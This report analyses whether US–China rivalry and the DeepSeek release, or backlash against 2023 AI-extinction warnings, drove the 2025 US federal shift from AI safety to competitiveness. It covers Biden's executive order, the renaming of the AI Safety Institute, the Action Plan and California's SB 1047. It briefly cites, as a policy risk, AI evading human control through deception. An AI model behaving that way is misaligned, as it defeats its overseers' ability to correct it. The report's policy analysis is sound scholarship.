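# US–China competition, DeepSeek and the 2025 US turn from AI safety

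## What was the 2025 turn from AI safety, and what would count as an independent cause?

In 2025 the US federal government changed how it talked about artificial intelligence (AI) and what it asked of the companies that build it. Officials under President Joe Biden had presented AI policy mainly as a way to prevent serious harm from AI systems (a safety framing). Officials under President Donald Trump, who returned to office on January 20, 2025, presented it mainly as a way to keep a national lead, usually over China (a competitiveness framing). In this report, "the turn" means the shift in federal policy and language from safety to competitiveness during that year.

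There are two competing explanations for the turn. The backlash explanation is that the 2023 warnings that AI might cause human extinction overreached and so provoked it. The competition explanation is that rivalry with China would have produced it whatever safety advocates had said. The best-known evidence for the competition explanation came in January 2025, when R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, unsettled assumptions about the American lead. Calmer warnings in 2023 might have kept safety on the federal agenda if the backlash explanation is right, but would not have if the competition explanation is right.

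### What Washington had built by the end of 2024

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350. The statement proposed no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, added only that it was not too early for guardrails and new institutions, and that governments should address the extinction risk while dealing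 with present risks such as misinformation.

Five months later, on October 30, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Its strictest provision, Section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from every company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

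Companies had to report on:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws, and what they had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department set the technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to declare each cluster's location and computing power.

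Section 4.2 imposed a duty to report to the government, with no licence requirement and no power to stop a release. The harms listed in the order's opening section are fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and threats to national security, not extinction. The order comes closest to the May 2023 statement in its clause on evading human control and a line asking for red-team results on self-replication. It also devoted one of its eight principles to equity and civil rights, and Biden wrote in it that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". An opponent in 2025 could have objected to the paperwork, the civil-rights agenda or the fear of losing control of AI, so hostility to the order does not by itself show hostility to the warnings of May 2023.

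In the same week, the UK held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not. The declaration also recognised the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" rules, wording that would not have been unusual in 2025.

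At the summit, the US government announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) described its job as evaluating the most advanced models, developing standards for safety and security testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and working with similar institutes abroad. A year later, the US Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in an AI safety consortium. AISI had also reached its first agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would work with AISI on research, testing and evaluation. By the end of 2024, the federal government had one compulsory instrument, the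 reporting duty, and one testing body that relied on agreements with developers.

### January to July 2025

Trump revoked the compulsory instrument, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, his first day back in office, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set the aim of "global AI dominance" and asked for an action plan within 180 days. The DeepSeek shock followed. When markets opened on January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). In February, the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, Fortune (2025) reported, and nobody at AISI had been invited, according to Axios (2025).

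AISI's future was uncertain for months. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) described an institute about to be gutted, because the administration was dismissing employees on probation and most of AISI's staff were on probation, since the institute was new. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had narrowly escaped the deepest cuts and that the new name being considered still included "safety". Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July.

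| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Counsel Stack |
| January 23 | Executive Order 14179 makes AI dominance US policy | White House |
| January 27 | Nvidia's shares plunge after DeepSeek's release | Chatham House |
| February 10–11 | Vice President JD Vance calls for less regulation at the Paris summit; the US refuses to sign its declaration | Fortune |
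| February 19 | NIST staff on probation expect dismissal | Axios |
| May 29 | "Center for AI Safety and Leadership" emerges as AISI's planned name | Axios |
| June 3 | AISI becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Department of Commerce |
| July 23 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | AGORA |

Lutnick explained the new name in two sentences, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Neither sentence mentions China or extinction. The complaint also fits AISI poorly, since the institute worked through voluntary agreements and regulated nobody. It is a much better fit for the order that Trump had already revoked. In late January it was not obvious that Lutnick would want to change the institute at all, since Fortune recalled that he had been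 full of praise for NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing that month.

Under his statement, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This is recognisably AISI's work. The statement leaves out authentication of AI-generated content and does not mention partner institutes. It adds evaluations of adversaries' AI systems, a search for back doors in them, assessments of "the state of international AI competition", and an instruction to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

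Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support for the continuity. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The task list supports MacKenzie's view of what CAISI's testers would do with an American model, but it supports Carvao's on nearly everything else, especially whom the institute was meant to protect and from what.

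### What the Action Plan dropped and what it kept

The Plan's full title begins *Winning the Race*, and its opening page quotes Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the press release, Marco Rubio, then Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, called victory "non-negotiable" (White House, 2025). Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, saw the Plan's focus as supremacy "in the race with China", and Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, described a "marked tone shift". The competitive tone is hard to dispute, but the recommendations in the Plan's third pillar count against the claim that it abandoned AI safety.

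The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, begins with deregulation. In it, the White House criticizes Biden's order for foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime" and does not replace the duty to report. NIST is to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, though the White House says there that it does not want to interfere with "prudent laws". The White House also wants a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations, in case they rest on theories of liability that burden innovation. The Plan encourages open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, partly for their "geostrategic value".

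Then there is the safety work, and there is a good deal of it:

- **Interpretability and control.** The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems (the most capable at a given time) "are poorly understood". It recommends a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, together with CAISI, on interpretability, AI control systems and robustness against attack.
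- **Evaluations.** CAISI and NIST are to publish guidelines for agencies that test AI systems, hold meetings at least twice a year and support a science of measurement. Regulators, "over time", should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.
- **Dangerous capabilities.** CAISI is to test frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
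- **Biosecurity.** Institutions that take federal research money must buy synthetic genetic material only from providers that screen sequences and verify customers. Here the White House wants enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
- **Incident response.** Federal playbooks for cyber incidents are to cover failures of AI systems, and a new centre is to share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure.

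The justification for this work changed. In the Plan, interpretability matters because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake". Testing American models matters because America leads, so the dangers in its models show what its adversaries will soon have. Of the dangers people worried about in 2023, the federal programme still includes most of the work on biological weapons, but not on discrimination. It still funds research on control, but evasion of human control, one of the order's three examples of a serious danger, is not on the list of risks that CAISI should test for.

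The turn was therefore large in language and in law, where the one compulsory duty disappeared, but rather small in the technical programme. A recommendation in the Plan does not prove that an agency acted on it. Names are also a poor measure of the turn. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from its consortium's name too, to reflect goals that now included innovation and adoption (The National, 2026), but that same spring the government was expanding its testing of new models.

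### The two explanations

The backlash explanation has a plausible mechanism. The 2023 statement put the risk from AI beside nuclear war, on evidence that most officials could not check, and Biden's order and AISI followed within months. Some of the loudest warnings came from the heads of companies that regulation would cover, which invited the suspicion that they wanted rules their smaller rivals could not afford. Trump's officials voiced this suspicion. In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, speaks of a "doomer industrial complex" and of a strategy of regulatory capture "based on fearmongering", while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complains of "a general atmosphere of fear" in international talks on AI. These remarks strongly suggest that the warnings affected them. They don't settle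 whether resentment of the warnings moved anyone to act, or whether people who had already decided to deregulate found the warnings convenient to mock.

Supporters of the competition explanation argue that reports and tests take up time that US developers can't spare if China is close behind, so any government that cared about the lead would drop such requirements. On this view, the race argument, that regulating US developers would hand the lead in AI to China, can arise without any warning about extinction. In February 2025, Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported that DeepSeek had drawn world leaders' attention to competition with China, and that safety groups were already reframing their case in response. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement, now argued for export controls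 (US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, above all to China) and federal support for domestic chipmaking as steps towards AI safety.

But China was already a rival in 2023, when Biden signed his order and both countries backed the declaration at Bletchley. The rivalry can therefore explain the 2025 turn only if it grew or if something else changed how people responded to it. The obvious candidates are DeepSeek, which may have intensified the rivalry, and the election, which may have changed the response.

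Neither explanation has much to do with the election, and both are weaker for it. Fortune mentioned Trump's antipathy to his predecessor's policies. Chatham House listed the revocation and DeepSeek alongside a third development, the growing power of technology companies to set the agenda, and noted the executives' presence at the inauguration. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), written on February 5, lists Trump's orders, the companies' appetite for deregulation and the new Chinese models together as the political backdrop to the Paris summit. Executive Order 14179 objects to "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas", which seems aimed at the civil-rights parts of Biden's programme, and it does not name China. Disproving the backlash explanation would therefore do little to establish the competition explanation.

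### Contribution, sufficiency and necessity

"Competition with China caused the turn" can mean at least three things. It can mean that competition contributed, as one of several causes, by making the turn more likely, faster or more extreme. It can mean that competition was sufficient, so that, given everything else about 2025, it would have produced the turn even if nobody had signed anything in 2023. Or it can mean that competition was necessary, so that the turn would not have happened without it.

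The 2025 turn followed both the US–China rivalry and the warnings of 2023. The rivalry was sufficient if the turn would still have happened without the warnings, and necessary if the turn would not have happened with the warnings but without the rivalry. Neither situation has been observed. Officials' statements about beating China were made when both the rivalry and the warnings were present, so by themselves they support only the claim that the rivalry contributed to the turn.

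The competition explanation requires competition to be an independent cause, one that would have been sufficient to produce the turn without the other proposed cause, the warnings. It doesn't require competition to be necessary, though people often confuse the two. Suppose that two committees can each kill a bill, and both vote it down. Neither vote was necessary, because the other was enough to kill the bill. The 2025 turn may have been overdetermined in the same way, with the rivalry and resentment of the warnings each enough to cause it. If so, the backlash explanation is right that the warnings could have done the damage, but wrong that gentler warnings would have prevented it.

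The warnings may also have fed the rivalry, though this is more of a conjecture. A government will want to be the first to have a technology that eminent scientists rank with nuclear weapons. To the extent that talk of extinction persuaded Washington that AI was worth racing for, competition would have displaced safety without being independent of what safety advocates had said. That link does not appear in Lutnick's statement or Executive Order 14179, and it would be hard to prove. But because it is possible, independence has to be shown and cannot be assumed just because competition with China and extinction risk are different subjects.

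### Four tests

With no access to the missing worlds, the best available course is to ask what each explanation predicts about this one.

A cause must come before the act it is supposed to explain. DeepSeek's shock to the markets came a week after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, so it cannot have caused the revocation, though it may have influenced the AI Action Plan in July. The broader US–China rivalry is much older and easily passes this test, as do the warnings. The test is good at ruling out causes of particular acts but poor at choosing among those that remain, which is one reason to examine the turn act by act.

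**Did officials give the race with China as their reason?** Rubio gave it as a reason for the Plan. Lutnick gave censorship and regulation as reasons for renaming AISI. Stated reasons are weak evidence because they are easy to give, and "we must beat China" is among the easiest because almost nobody in Washington will argue against it. Stated reasons are stronger evidence when an official gives them before the decision, ties them to a specific measure, or accepts some disadvantage that follows from them.

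**Did others exposed to the rivalry act alike?** If the rivalry is enough to displace safety, it should also have done so in the American states, allied governments and public opinion that felt it. These comparisons come closest to showing what would have happened under different conditions, because the mix of warnings, rivalry and politics varied from place to place. However, some governments may have simply copied the US. The UK dropped "safety" from its institute's name within days of the Paris summit, as Tech Brew noted, which could have been a response to China or an attempt to please Washington.

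If the rivalry with China displaced AI safety, safety should stay displaced while the rivalry continues. Platformer reported that by the spring of 2026 Trump's officials were discussing pre-release review, meaning government testing of a frontier model before the public can use it, because the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at cyberattacks had alarmed them. This seems to be evidence that the rivalry was not a sufficient cause. A defender of the competition explanation can answer that the rivalry was enough to push safety aside while the dangers looked speculative, and stopped being enough once officials thought they had seen one. That position is coherent, but it is weaker than the claim that competition would have displaced safety whatever anybody said.

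## How much of the turn was decided before DeepSeek?

Donald Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order on December 2, 2023, less than five weeks after Biden signed it and more than a year before DeepSeek released R1. Barton's (2023) *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids* covered the campaign rally in Iowa where he made the promise for the local paper. His stated reason was free speech, rather than China or a belief that fears of extinction were exaggerated. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, Trump said he would cancel the order on his first day back and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". He also claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, had used AI to censor political speech.

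This is an odd complaint about that particular order. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* pointed out that the order did not cover social media moderation, beyond a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content. Trump may simply have added AI to his existing quarrel over online speech.

The promise became party policy the following summer. A committee of the Republican National Committee voted for the platform on July 8, 2024, and convention delegates adopted it on July 15, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. In it, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development, and to support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place.

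By July there were two grounds for repealing the AI order, innovation and ideology, and the first was new since Cedar Rapids. The platform put the AI plank under the heading "Champion Innovation", between cryptocurrency and space. It dealt with China in the chapter on trade, which promised to revoke China's trade status, phase out imports of essential goods and stop Chinese purchases of American property. That chapter was an obvious place to present the repeal as a move against China, but the platform didn't do so. The idea was available, since the Washington Examiner reported that same month that critics of the order had warned it would put American dominance over rivals like China at risk. The party gave Defense One no explanation of the plank.

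In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there who supports deregulation, did call the plank an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone, by decree. He told Defense One that Biden's order had politicised AI and derailed bipartisan momentum for legislation. His explanation doesn't depend on warnings about extinction, since a long executive order solely on algorithmic discrimination could have provoked the same backlash.

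Voters also showed little sign of opposing the order, and the pressure for repeal came from a narrower group. Defense One cited Ipsos polling from autumn 2023 in which more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's measures, including standards and tests to make AI systems safe.

### The investors and advisers

In July 2024 Elon Musk and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. Andreessen, a member of Meta's board, had criticised the part of Biden's order that put models above a computing threshold under government scrutiny. Fortune reported that on a podcast explaining the endorsement he objected to "onerous regulations" at home "while China lights up on this". Horowitz read the Republican plank aloud, said it sounded like a good plan, and said he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner.

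This is the race argument, made six months before R1 by people with influence over the candidate. The plank's promise to repeal the order was already more than seven months old, so it did not come from the dinner. At most, the investors may have added the complaint about innovation, which was missing in Iowa, but that is a guess.

Others in the campaign had different concerns. JD Vance told a Senate hearing that July that fears of harmful AI were being used to justify "preemptive overregulation attempts" that would entrench the existing tech giants. His complaint fits the backlash explanation better than the competition explanation. Trump mentioned AI only once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say that the country would need twice as much electricity.

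Musk didn't clearly belong to either side. After endorsing Trump, he still cautiously supported SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risk, so people could join Trump's camp and still worry about AI's dangers.

After the election, people from several of these circles moved into government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley Sold Washington an AI Race* (May 2026) describes their ties to the industry. David Sacks was an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. Vance had worked for a venture fund of Peter Thiel, who later put $15 million behind his Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. On January 21, 2025, the day after the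 inauguration and six days before the market fall, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Companies had also been edging away from safety on their own account. In Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, published before the inauguration, an investor's newsletter found the safety debate "much cooler" in 2024 than in 2023. Its explanation was a mixture:

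- Governments had taken up some of the safety advocates' demands, such as testing before release.
- Many predicted harms, including an election ruined by deepfakes, had not arrived.
- AI companies needed to make money.
- Trump's likely return had sent them rushing to rebrand as champions of American values.

The newsletter also offers some support for the backlash explanation. It suggests that companies "likely" rethought their position when they saw fears of extinction turned into Californian bills. This is informed speculation about the motives of companies, not federal officials.

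### The race argument from 2017 to 2024

The argument predates Andreessen. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That same year, according to *New Yorker* reporting retold by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

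Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018, when the Senate called him in over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies, and said that Americans would fall behind if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his prepared notes, which included the answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

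The subject that day was privacy, and Zuckerberg argued that regulation helps China. He did so five years before the Center for AI Safety's statement, and his argument did not depend on anyone having overstated the risk of extinction.

People drew quite different conclusions from the race argument. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The recommendations that Transformer lists are more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. None of these would remove a rule on AI developers.

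Biden's officials also believed in the race with China. Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, wrote in January 2025 that all their background conversations with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". These officials had also made AI companies report on their safety tests. In 2024, GZERO Media reported, Kamala Harris promised that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century. Her party's platform gave the influence of hostile countries as a reason to write rules for technology and avoid "a race to the bottom". For seven years, then, politicians who took the rivalry seriously could support or oppose regulation.

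Some people made both the warning and the race argument. Abiri recounts that two months after signing the extinction statement, Dario Amodei told Congress that AI posed grave threats to national security within two to three years, and that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. Transformer also names Jason Matheny among the people behind the chip restrictions of October 2022. He had researched existential risk at Oxford before working for Schmidt's commission and then in Biden's White House. These examples weaken the idea that the two causes were wholly separate, because some of the people who feared powerful AI also helped to build the case for racing. But they were doing so before 2023, so the extinction statement cannot have started the case for racing.

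There is some testimony that the argument worked. In 2024 Responsible Statecraft reported Andreessen's claim that policymakers who favoured regulating AI changed their tune to "we need to beat the Chinese" once he brought up China. The journalist Shakeel Hashim said in the same article that experienced lobbyists talked about China "because it works". Andreessen was describing his own powers of persuasion, and Hashim was inferring the effect from the lobbyists' behaviour. (Hashim edits Transformer and co-wrote the research behind its article, so the two articles are not independent witnesses.)

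Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, provides better evidence. Responsible Statecraft reported that he had ruled out Republican support for any meaningful AI regulation in order to uphold American technological dominance. He had power over legislation, and he gave this reason before anyone in Congress had cause to think about DeepSeek. This is the sort of evidence one would expect to find if the older rivalry did influence Republican policy.

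### California's SB 1047

The first big test of the race argument was a safety bill in California, a state with a Democratic governor. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, described it more modestly in his newsletter thezvi, saying that a company that spent $100 million on a model would have to write, publish and follow a safety protocol.

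Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, fearing it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The China argument came from stopsb1047.com, a campaign website funded by Andreessen Horowitz. It urged Californians to contact their assembly members because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports.

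Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His objections, which Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, set out over three pages, were these:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It took no account of where a system was used. A large model doing something basic would face strict standards, whether or not it handled sensitive data or critical decisions.
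- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

In his veto message, Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation and boasted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention China or any other foreign competitor. The only race he mentioned was the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy". Michigan Public (2024) itself added the context of Silicon Valley's part in "the global AI race" when it reported the veto.

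Many people thought Newsom's reasons were insincere. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had worried only weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect", and now seemed to be complaining that it restricted too few companies. He argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. He suspected that the real reasons were some combination of concern for the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. If he was right, lobbyists might have made the China argument to Newsom in private while their allies made it in public.

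That can't be excluded. Still, if the governor wanted a public justification for a veto that pleased the industry, he could have used the China argument, which already had its own website. He objected to model size instead, so either the China argument did not persuade him or he did not expect it to persuade Californians.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also seems to have come less from resentment of the people who had warned about catastrophe than from a politician's tendency to discount harms that nobody had yet seen. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", but he wanted evidence. He praised the US AI Safety Institute for guarding against "demonstrable risks", a phrase Howard Lutnick would use eight months later when he renamed it, and contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills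 he had just signed on "specific, known risks". His demand for evidence was enough to stop the bill, without any influence from DeepSeek or a Trump administration.

### The orders of January 20 and 23

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of his inauguration, GZERO Media reported. He did so through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which is mostly a list of the Biden orders and memoranda it rescinded. Trump counted 78 of them in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank.

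He gave one justification for the whole list, saying that diversity programmes had corrupted American institutions, open borders had endangered the public, and "climate extremism" had driven up prices and "overburdened businesses with regulation". The complaint about regulation is the closest he came to a reason that might apply to AI, but he was talking about climate policy. Artificial intelligence appears only in the title of the order he was revoking, and China does not appear at all.

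In March Trump had to notify Congress of the revocation, because Biden's AI order had amended an earlier one that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. His letter, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), again gives no reason, though DeepSeek had been famous for seven weeks by then. But one would not expect a statutory notice to argue for the decision, so the omission is only weak evidence about his motives.

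Trump did give reasons in Executive Order 14179, which he signed on January 23. The order sought AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The last two aims frame AI as a matter of competitiveness, and "human flourishing" comes from the Republican platform. Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered AI dominance. He also gave his budget director 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI. As Fortune (2025) noted, he did not say which existing policies were holding AI back.

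Abiri writes that Trump was "explicitly tying deregulation to the strategic aim of outpacing China". "Explicitly" is too strong, since the order doesn't name China, but the interpretation is not unreasonable. The order sought global dominance, and China was the only serious rival in January 2025. The accompanying fact sheet, which Abiri quotes, called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

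Trump signed both orders before the market fall of January 27, although the Federal Register printed the first on January 28 and the second on January 31. R1 came out on the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but he had been promising to do so for over thirteen months.

Transformer quotes Sacks as saying afterwards that R1 proved Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This justification became available after the decision, though it may well explain why nobody in the administration reconsidered.

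The timing rules out the DeepSeek shock as a cause of the revocation, but not the older rivalry. Andreessen and Scalise had both linked lighter regulation to beating China or keeping American dominance in 2024, and Trump's advisers came from circles where that link was common. But everything Trump and his party said about revoking the order, from Cedar Rapids to item (ggg), counts against the rivalry as the main cause. So does the fact that Biden issued the order while facing the same China. Harris had presented the order to the world at the London summit, and it is hard to imagine her revoking it in January 2025, whatever she thought of China.

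The backlash explanation doesn't account for the revocation of Biden's AI order any better, and the change of party looks like a better explanation than either. Trump revoked 77 other Biden documents at the same time, on subjects from Arctic drilling to electric cars, so he would probably have revoked a large AI order from Biden even if no scientist had ever mentioned extinction. The timing does fit a backlash, since the extinction statement, Biden's order and Trump's promise to revoke it came within about six months, but Trump's complaint was about censorship.

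Much else was still open on the morning of January 27. Trump had set the aim of the Action Plan and chosen the officials who would write it, but had not settled its contents. He had not decided the future of the AI Safety Institute, which neither order mentions, and his delegation had not yet gone to Paris. DeepSeek could have influenced all three.

### Interest and belief

Several scholars say the race argument has lasted because it is useful to those who make it. Abiri calls the policy it supports the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that a country must minimise any rule that might slow its developers because the first to reach the most advanced AI can lock in the lead. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and the extra speed brings more security than the lost oversight would have. He rejects all three claims. On the first, he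 cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which would make any lead too brief to be worth giving up safety for. He thinks the idea survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

The research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hashim and their co-authors, on which the Transformer article draws, adds a record of who said what and what they stood to gain. It also argues that the race may not exist in the form Americans imagine. Chinese planners did not mention AGI in the AI+ Initiative, their most comprehensive AI strategy, and focused on spreading AI through the economy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) likewise argues that the contest is neither a race nor worth running.

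*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the cold-war framing largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security, while some other critics blame companies. If this is right, lobbyists were making their argument to people who already partly believed it.

Defenders of the race argument would say something close to this. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises American strategy as incomplete but accepts that it "reflects genuine strategic concerns" and that the competition is real. The Transformer article concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The critics also have funding ties. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that also funded think tanks close to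 Biden's AI policy.

The sincerity of those who warned about China matters less to explaining the turn than it seems to. Even if every investor who gave such a warning in 2024 cared only about his portfolio, the warning would have been worth making only if officials feared losing to China. In that case, the rivalry partly caused the turn through its effect on officials. A false belief about Chinese plans could have had the same effect as a true one.

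The critics' evidence does count against a different claim, that the rivalry by itself left officials no choice. Zuckerberg used China to resist privacy rules, Schmidt's commission to ask for defence money, and Andreessen's firm to fight SB 1047. They could all use the same rivalry for such different aims because it did not, on its own, determine which of their demands Washington should meet.

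## What did the DeepSeek release change?

Trump had revoked Biden's AI order before the DeepSeek shock, so the shock could only have affected what officials, legislators and companies did afterwards. DeepSeek was a small company in Hangzhou that began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone could download the weights of both models.

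### The two models and the six million dollars

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few specialised parts of the network. It therefore uses only 37 billion parameters per token, which saves a great deal of computation. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek-AI (2024) claimed that V3 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market as a slower version of a leading chip.

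*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how R1 was made by training V3's base model further through trial and error. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced 16 answers. A program rewarded answers that were correct and properly laid out, and training then made the model more likely to produce those that had scored above the group's average. The first version was given no examples of how to reason, and its accuracy on the AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and trained the model again.

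The result came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported for both:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
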